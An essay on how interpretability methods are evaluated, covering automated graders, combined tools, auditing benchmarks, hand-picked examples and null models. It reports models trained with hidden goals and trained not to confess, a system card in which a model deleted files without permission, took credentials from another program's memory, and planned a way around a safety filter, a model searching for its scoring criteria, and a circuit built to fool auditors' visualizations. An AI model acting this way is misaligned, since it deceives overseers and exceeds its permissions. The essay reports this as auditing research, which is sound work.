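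An auditing agent also used the autoencoder to investigate a model with a hidden goal. The agent could find the root cause of the model's quirks without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the quirks to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks it found.

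### Who checks the machine

Machines now do much of the checking as well. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. A language model graded each explanation, and a single positive grade was enough to flag the transcript. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model's grades on 97 per cent of them.

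That is very little human labour for a large study, but small errors matter when a machine makes thousands of judgements. If the grader had wrongly flagged 3 per cent of explanations, independently of one another, it would have flagged 78 per cent of transcripts with nothing to find. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, so its real rate of false alarms must have been much lower. This result is more reassuring than the 97 per cent figure.

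The researchers also needed a grader for the auditing agent's reports. They marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with their marks. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but the same 22 reports can't also serve as an independent test of it.

With automation, people no longer have to generate every interpretation, and they may not have to check every one if they can establish that a tool is reliable. They can test this well when they can compare the tool's answers with something known, such as the text the model has just read or a flaw that colleagues have implanted. Reliability is much harder to test for a real model's beliefs or goals, where people have to assume that the tool behaves as it did on the test cases. That assumption may fail for a new model, so people would have to repeat at least some of the checks.

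They would also need the right expertise. Barez (2026), in *Automated interp Research Agenda*, proposes a system that lets specialists in other fields question a model, receive explanations in their own terms and order corrections, without knowing how AI works. A doctor could tell whether an explanation of a diagnosis made medical sense, but not whether it described how the model actually reached that diagnosis.

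Explaining a model through conversation makes evaluation even harder. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) favours explanations that a person and a model develop together, but acknowledges that the person's replies become part of the method. Two people may get different explanations from the same model, which makes results hard to reproduce.

### Counting the hours

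Researchers could settle the dispute directly by measuring the skilled labour behind each correct explanation, including time spent choosing tasks, repairing tools and rejecting wrong answers. They could do this for models of increasing size, using flaws or mechanisms that another team had implanted and never published, so that an agent couldn't rely on remembered answers. They would also include some plausible false explanations to see how many the checkers accepted, and hold back one type of flaw until they had finished building the tools.

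If the hours of human work grew much more slowly than the models and few false explanations got through, even for the unfamiliar flaw, automation would have resolved the objection about human effort. Human labour would still limit what interpretability can do if people had to spend the time they saved on checking, or could save it only by accepting more errors.

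## Do interpretability methods work better in combination?

A machine that can run one interpretability tool can usually run several, so combining tools need not take much extra work. Casper thinks the field should build a toolbox instead of searching for one method that does everything, just as progress on ImageNet came from combining many improvements.

The comparison leaves out the difficulty of deciding which interpretability tool to believe when several give different answers about the same model. Those improvements all went into a single network that gave a single answer, and the ImageNet score showed whether each one helped.

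### When a second tool helps

Suppose three tools each find 40 per cent of a network's flaws. If they miss flaws independently, about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) escape all three, so together the tools find about 78 per cent. If they all find the same flaws, the total stays at 40 per cent.

False alarms add up too. If each tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound components, again independently, the three flag about 14 per cent between them. How much this matters depends on what people do with the alarms. In a network with 1,000 components, 10 of them faulty, the results would be:

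| Which alarms people investigate | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Those from one tool | 4 | about 50 |
| Those from any of the three | about 8 | about 141 |
| Those on which at least two agree | 3 or 4 | about 7 |

Investigating every alarm from any tool finds roughly twice as many flaws as using a single tool, but nearly triples the wasted work. Investigating only when two tools agree finds slightly fewer flaws than using a single tool, but a third of the alarms are real, compared with about one in 13 for a single tool.

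In practice, interpretability tools rarely fail independently. For example, the passages that large SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that small SAEs reconstruct poorly, so a second SAE is a weak check on the first.

### Nine tools and twelve trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of a toolbox of interpretability methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They implanted twelve trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier, by training it further on data in which they had altered a small share of the images or labels. Four trojans were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley face pasted into the picture, four by a visual style, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork. The network labelled about 31 per cent of photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

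The researchers then used nine tools to produce images that might reveal each trigger. Four were kinds of feature visualization, and one, TABOR, was a security tool for reconstructing triggers. The other four came from research on attacks: adversarial patches, two methods that use an image generator to make more natural-looking patches, and SNAFUE, which searches for real images that resemble the synthetic ones.

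For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All nine together | 49% |
| Patches from adjusting a generator's activations | 47% |
| Patches from retraining a generator | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 39% |
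| Visualization of the output neuron, drawn by a small network | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, drawn by a small network | 24% |
| TABOR | 18% |
| Visualization of the output neuron, built from waves | 12% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, built from waves | 12% |

Casper and colleagues take this as support for using several tools together, though they say the difference between the combination and the best single tool was not statistically significant. The difference was also small, at two percentage points for eight extra tools.

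The results for individual trojans explain why the gain was so small. For each of the twelve, at least one tool did better alone than all nine did together. With the strawberry patch, 69 per cent of people found the trigger when they saw only the images from the retrained generator, but 35 per cent did when they saw the images from all nine tools. Using only the best tool for each trojan would have given an average of 72 per cent. That figure is a little too high, because picking the best of nine results afterwards partly selects for luck. Still, the tools clearly complemented one another, and the participants couldn't tell which images to trust.

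Adding more tools of the wrong kind would not have helped. The researchers also tested 16 methods that mark the important parts of an image, using pictures that contained the trigger. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. No tool worked in general on the style trojans, and all nine together did worse than guessing on them.

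### One better tool, and four secret triggers

The score of 49 per cent became the target for a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry, an improved version of the retrained generator, set a new record. This single tool therefore scored higher than the combination of nine.

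Entrants could also try to identify four secret trojans. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two entries found all four, two found three and one found a single trigger. The two that found all four both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of them listed concepts that affected the trojaned network much more than the clean network. Five entries are too few to show that the comparison explains their success, but a clean network is a new source of information, unlike a second way of drawing the same trigger.

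Tools that suggest different answers are useful together if someone can easily test the suggestions. Between them, the three imperfect entries named all four triggers. But for one trojan they guessed "barrel", "carrot" and "basket", and for another "boxing gloves", "Christmas tree" and "potted plant", so a majority vote would have failed on both. A researcher could have settled the first case by adding each object to photographs and checking which one made the network answer "drum", as the trojan required.

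### Ensembles of circuit-finding methods

In circuit research, a computer can average the scores from several methods, so nobody has to choose between their results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Each method picked out the connections that mattered for a task, and the organisers measured the faithfulness of nine circuits ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network.

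They used two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is roughly the average faithfulness across the nine sizes. Higher is better, and like faithfulness, it can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 means a perfect match. Arad and colleagues consider CPR more useful for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD more useful for explaining everything the model does.

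Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined four methods. Three were versions of attribution patching, which is fast but approximate. The fourth, edge pruning, is slower and more precise, and learns through training which connections to keep. They tried averaging the three fast methods, using the scores from one of them as a starting point for edge pruning, and averaging all four. The CPR scores on the hidden test data were:

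| Method | Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | Choosing a name, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fast method alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three fast methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Fast method, then edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

The simple average helped on the two naming tasks but did badly on multiple choice. The organisers' results suggest that two of the three fast methods, which scored only 0.85 and 0.77 on that task, pulled the average down. Averaging cancels errors that differ between methods, but it gives a poor method as much weight as a good one. Mondorf and colleagues accept that equal weights may be a crude choice.

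The combination of all four did no better than the best fast method on CMD, where both averaged 0.03. (The two measures must use different selections of connections, since no circuit could average 1.83 and also stay within 0.03 of 1.) So the ensemble was better at finding components that help with the task, but its circuits matched the whole model's behaviour no more closely. Another team did especially well on CMD without an ensemble, by recalculating one method's scores on resampled data and dropping connections that seemed to help in some samples and hurt in others.

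These gains are real, but Mondorf and colleagues tested only two small models on two simple tasks, and all their combinations started from variants of one technique.

### How extra tools can distract an investigator

An audit is closer to an engineer's work, because the investigator has to choose tools and interpret the results. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit errors in how people score AI systems, and to hide this. Three of the four teams of human investigators discovered this hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show whether a combination of tools beat the best single one.

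Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an agent. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool:

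| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and conversations from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

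Text completion makes the model continue a passage outside the usual chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the agent often neglected the tools it had, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

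Several of the extra tools made the agent do worse, although an ideal investigator could have ignored them. The honesty vector often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those false leads. When the agent read Petri's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the agent's score.

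The Petri results also show how much complementary tools could add. The agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs with Petri that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with chat alone. The totals across both behaviours were almost equal, at 78 with Petri and 77 with chat alone. Using the better approach for each behaviour would have given 101 detections, but the agent had no way to know in advance which would work better.

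In other cases the second tool helped by showing the agent what to ask about. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so the agent didn't need access to the model's internals to find this flaw. Another model had a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The SAE features pointed to programming contests, which were relevant, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the habit.

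The benchmark counts a run as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't give the agent several extra tools at once in this comparison. They expect the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it to narrow as agents become more capable.

### When explanations disagree

People have trouble choosing between tools as well. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. 88 per cent almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 84 per cent said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan application where bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and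 towards approval under another.

The researchers defined six measures of agreement based on these interviews. One is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common. Another counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and age, their agreement is 1 on the first measure and ⅓ on the second. Tests with six explanation methods on real data confirmed that disagreement was common.

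Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of the answers, participants either didn't know how to decide or relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method. Using several methods doesn't help someone who always believes the same one.

These methods score inputs, whereas most of the disputed research examines a network's internals, so the percentages may not apply there. Researchers who study internals also lack a ground truth, however, so they face the same difficulty. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. That would reduce confusing results, but it would also make agreement weaker evidence, since the methods could then agree without being right.

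### Several methods on one question

Developers now combine methods when they examine a model before release. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, investigates why early versions sometimes took reckless actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic used SAEs, steering, activation verbalizers (which turn activations into written descriptions) and directions that represent emotions or character traits. It used similar methods in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

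The most convincing result came from combining two methods with different weaknesses. When the researchers steered the model towards calm, positive emotions, it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Steering can push a model into states it would never reach on its own, so they also looked at ordinary transcripts. In those, the positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar situations. That correlation could have another cause, but another cause wouldn't explain the effect of steering.

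Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they share a weakness. In one case, the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. SAE features for security risks activated, and the verbalizer described an attempt to extract secrets. Both tools read the same model's activations, which would probably contain such ideas whenever the model was writing commands like these, regardless of what it thought of the commands.

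Steering the model by strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it search for credentials less, because it more often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model didn't consider it. Someone who had only the feature's label would probably have expected the two changes to have opposite effects.

In another case the methods seemed to conflict. After a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the filter. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, but according to the verbalizer the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model avoiding a check, not a belief that this was wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers reached that conclusion after seeing both results, and the results would also fit if the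 verbalizer's innocent explanation were inaccurate. To choose between these interpretations, the researchers would need to test a prediction on which the two differ.

Anthropic also used its tools in sequence to monitor training. It flagged a transcript if any SAE feature on a list of worrying concepts was more active than in 99 per cent of a reference set. With 50 independent features, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story about deception. People then read the most worrying ones. In one of these, the model searched its files for the criteria that would decide its score.

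### Whether the objection still describes the field

Researchers no longer mostly study one technique at a time when they investigate a particular model. The curve detector studies were already an exception in 2020, and the Mythos investigation used at least four kinds of tool. The objection still holds for research that evaluates tools. Casper et al. and Mondorf et al. compared combinations of methods with the individual methods, but most benchmarks rank methods individually, and even AuditBench adds them one at a time.

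Results so far give only modest support to the critics' proposal to combine methods. Showing people nine sets of images was barely better than showing them only the best set, and a single improved tool then beat all nine. Pragmatists would expect this, since they try simple methods first. For example, one steering vector was enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was unreliable. Combinations did better when the tools were used for different tasks, such as finding a question for the agent to ask with an SAE, or testing what a feature did with steering. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, several of which researchers chose as illustrations.

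To test properly whether tools work better together, researchers could give the same investigator every combination of a few tools. Five tools make 32 combinations, including no tools. On AuditBench's 56 models, with 16 runs each, that would take 28,672 runs, which is feasible for an agent but not for people. Every combination would get the same total budget, because time spent on a second tool could have been spent using the first more thoroughly. Some models would have no implanted flaw, and the investigator would have to commit to one answer or none, so that false alarms counted against it.

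The critics would be right that researchers should combine interpretability tools if combinations consistently beat the best single tool at finding flaws that nobody had used to develop the tools. If combinations found more flaws only by raising more false alarms, or if spending extra time with the best tool worked as well, researchers would do better to improve their tools one at a time.

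## Do hand-picked examples mislead?

Researchers choose which components to show in a paper, which inputs to interpret a component with, and which explanation to keep when several fit. Each choice can make a finding look more solid than it is. Avoiding one of these problems doesn't rule out the others, since a researcher who picks neurons at random can still interpret them from a misleading set of sentences.

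### Choosing which components to show

Casper's example is a 2017 article on feature visualization by Olah and colleagues. Its cover shows striking images that are easy to describe. Casper looked at random visualizations from a deep layer of another image classifier, Inception-v4, in OpenAI's online collection. He found them noticeably less clear and says that, in his experience, they are typical. The comparison would be better if both sets came from the same network, but it still shows that readers can infer little from a cover.

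Casper admits that he also puts his best examples in the first figure, because they help readers build intuition. He objects when a whole argument rests on a series of hand-picked examples, with no correction for the number of hypotheses the researchers tried.

That correction matters because networks have so many parts. Suppose a network has 10,000 meaningless neurons, and a test for meaningful neurons wrongly passes 1 per cent of them. A researcher who tests them all will find 100 that seem meaningful. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false success at about 1 per cent, the researcher would need a test that wrongly passes only one meaningless neuron in a million.

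It takes less work to test the 100 neurons again on new data, where about one should pass by luck. This works only if the test's mistakes are random. If some property of the neurons makes the test give the same wrong result every time, all 100 will pass again.

There is some evidence that selection matters less than Casper fears. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the kind of test that Zimmermann and colleagues later used. People saw examples and predicted which of two photographs would excite a unit in InceptionV1. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were feature visualizations. They were only slightly more accurate on units the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random units, and the difference was not statistically significant.

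But only ten people took part in that comparison, so it could easily have missed a real difference. People could also match images without knowing what the images had in common, as in the later experiment, so an obscure visualization might score as well as a clear one.

In the same experiment, ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped people more than feature visualizations did. With photographs, accuracy rose to 92 per cent and people answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, experts in neural networks did no better than other people, and photographs again helped both groups more.

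One of Casper's readers defended visualization, arguing that a synthesised image may isolate the property that excites a neuron, while photographs can leave it unclear which of their many properties does so. Casper agreed that synthesised images and photographs are useful together, but still wanted researchers to test both methods on practical tasks.

### Choosing which inputs to look at

A randomly chosen neuron can still mislead if the researcher sees it respond to only one kind of input. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most and looked for a pattern. The top sentences for neuron 221 had an obvious pattern in each of these datasets, but never the same one:

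| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | they ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | they start with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this was, the researchers had two people judge sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets contained top sentences and which contained random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. A researcher with only one dataset would have been confident but wrong about what the neuron meant in general. Random directions in the layer produced patterns as often as neurons did.

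According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the illusion arises because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and places sentences from different datasets in different regions of activation space. The top ten sentences for a neuron are the ones furthest along its direction. They are often close neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the neuron has nothing to do with what they share. Similarly, a list of Italy's northernmost villages would include many German-speaking ones, while Norway's would include fishing villages. Someone who saw only the Italian list might think that people speak more German the further north they live.

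Annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there. The one who reported the most patterns per set reported almost three times as many as the one who reported the fewest.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of word and neuron pairs showed a steady trend, meaning that the word became consistently more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is more than the roughly 0.5 per cent expected if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated.

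The experiment covers one model, mostly at its last layer, so the illusion may be more or less common in other models. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, which is sensible however common the illusion is.

Feature visualization does not depend on a dataset, because a program synthesises the image. But the network does not normally receive such images, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it can process them quite differently from photographs. They inserted a circuit of six units into InceptionV1, one of which detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image. The circuit passes on the response of a feather detector, for example, when the input is a photograph, and the response of a donut detector when it is synthesised. Visualizing the circuit's output therefore produces an image of a donut,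 although on photographs the circuit responds only to feathers.

The researchers could make the visualization show anything, including the Mona Lisa, with a small change to the network. When they replaced the visualizations of every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another classifier, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical images without affecting accuracy.

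A company could use such a trick to deceive an auditor, but nobody would expect one in an ordinary network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks they had not altered. If a visualization of a cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, the visualization should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. The researchers found that visualizations mostly activated different units than photographs did. They also proved that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only if the researcher already knows a lot about the network.

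The researchers don't conclude that feature visualization is useless. The 82 per cent accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that it conveys something about how a network responds to photographs, but feature visualization is weak evidence without other tests.

### Choosing which explanation to keep

Even when the components and inputs are chosen fairly, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

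A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps, so one might expect a look inside the network to reveal which method it uses.

The researchers tried both usual strategies. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

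They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that carry out the algorithms' steps. A group passed if patching it always changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

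The totals may exaggerate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. A more troubling result is that two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test. The networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

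The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simpler example to show how this happens. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if a researcher removes either neuron, so A alone and B alone each look like a complete circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

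The researcher can rule out B alone by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if B were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit that contains both. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create a similar difficulty, but researchers can't know in advance which experiments will distinguish the rival explanations there.

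Pragmatists can reply that more than one explanation may be good enough. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable if researchers say what the explanation is for. The position is less reassuring if the purpose is safety, because two explanations that match on every tested input may differ on a new one.

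A dispute about patching was partly about this question. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that when researchers patch a direction in a model's activations, they may get the expected output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the cases Makelov's team had found in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its method. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also argued that the explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is a good defence of the method as a tool, but it doesn't show that the model normally works the way the explanations describe.

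### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Any response had to be a false positive, which made the salmon a null model.

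An untrained network can serve the same purpose for interpretability. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

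Some maps looked more reliable than they were. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several of the network's layers, but the new map no longer matched the original on which parts of the picture counted for the answer and which counted against it. Maps also looked plausible for networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images. Casper's distrust of evaluation by intuition seems right here, because people could not tell from the maps whether a network had learned anything meaningful.

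But a comparison with a null model can also be unfair to a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of a trained network may look much like an outline of that object. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

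Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether marks in a text correctly showed where the feature was active.

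In many cases the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. The gap was wider for small models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer. So a check that works on a toy model may not work on a larger one.

The labels for the random models may have been accurate. A random network can still respond similarly each time it receives the word "Tuesday", so an SAE may find a feature for that word, and the label "Tuesday" will predict well when the feature is active. When the researchers removed this regularity by giving a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, the scores fell to about chance. A high score is therefore evidence that a label is accurate, but not that the model learned anything interesting.

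Heap and colleagues found another measure that did separate trained models from random ones. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words than features from random models, which stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that average labelling scores can't show that SAEs find something real in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

### A null test for probes

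*Dead Salmons* describes how to turn a comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to several randomised copies, then calculates how surprising the trained network's score is:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)
    / (1 + number of random networks)
```

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 0.01.

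Experiments with probes show how much a result can depend on the baseline. One probe predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. It beat guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer. Another probe identified parts of speech, and it beat the probes on random networks only at BERT's middle layers.

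Neither result shows that BERT ignores the information. A random network preserves much information about which words a text contains, and those words often reveal the part of speech or the reviewer's opinion. A probe that beats guessing may therefore rely on the input words rather than on anything the network has learned.

The third probe used Pythia-160M to estimate the map coordinates of places, following a well-known study of whether language models represent the world. The researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. The random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones.

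Training also produced the embeddings, so the model had learned some geography, but much of what the probe could read was there before the first layer. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have tested whether the model learned any geography at all, rather than what its later layers add. Researchers therefore need to say which null model they used and why.

### When one example is enough

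Hand-picked examples also have legitimate uses. They show readers what a method does. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work aims to find hypotheses rather than test them. A single case can prove that something exists, which is how the defenders use the curve detectors.

But that case has to be genuine, and a search through thousands of neurons can easily turn up false ones. Requiring a neuron to pass several different tests makes this much less likely. Suppose a meaningless neuron has a 1 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests. Its chance of passing all three is one in a million, so a search through 10,000 such neurons has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing a false case.

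The curve detectors have this kind of support, even though their tests were not fully independent. A neuron with one attractive visualization does not.

### Random samples, new predictions and null models

A random sample is the simplest way to find out how often a method works. If a researcher examines 50 randomly chosen neurons and can explain 30, the true share of explainable neurons is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. That range is wide but more informative than any number of hand-picked successes. Anthropic's test of Claude 3 Sonnet's features and Cammarata's audit of GPT-2 XL both used random samples.

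Random sampling does not prevent the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since they chose their neurons at random. To prevent it, a researcher has to write down an interpretation and use it to predict activations on data not used to form it, preferably from a different source. Huang and colleagues tested the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons this way, and many of them failed.

When several explanations still fit the evidence, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them, or at least stating that more than one fits. It also recommends repeating the analysis with different data and settings to see how much the explanation changes. Nobody can list every explanation that fits a large network, so in practice researchers would have to look for the most plausible alternatives and design experiments to distinguish between them.

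Researchers can often compare a result with a null model using little extra computing, for example by shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of the network. They don't have to retrain the network they are studying. Checking an SAE this way takes more computing, because they have to train a new SAE on each random network.

Pragmatists need these controls too. A probe may do well on a useful task because of the words in the prompt. If so, a probe on a random network would do about as well. Comparing the probe with other methods on the same trained network might not reveal this.

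Researchers can also report how many neurons, circuits or tasks they examined before choosing the ones in the paper. This takes almost no extra work, and readers would then know whether the researchers picked a convincing neuron from ten or from 10,000.

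## Do findings from toy models and toy tasks hold elsewhere?

A researcher can sample neurons at random, test each interpretation on new data and compare the results with an untrained network. The resulting finding may be sound for the network studied but not hold for others. This matters most for toy models, because few people care how a very small transformer adds numbers unless the finding applies to other models.

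Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding whether a finding holds elsewhere. He defines a "model instance" by its architecture, the random weights it starts with and its training data. Researchers study particular instances, often only on particular prompts, so a finding may not hold for other inputs to the same network, another training run, a different architecture or a larger model. Evidence that it holds in one of these cases is little evidence that it holds in the others.

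It also isn't obvious what counts as the same mechanism in two networks. The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect the third head in one model to match the third head in another. Trott suggests five ways in which components might correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth in the network.
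- **Relation:** they work with the same kinds of other components.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

He treats a shared function as the minimum, and the other four as extra evidence that two mechanisms are alike.

### How a small transformer adds

The best-understood toy model does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

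The trained network places each number on a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then combines the two angles and gives every possible answer c a score:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
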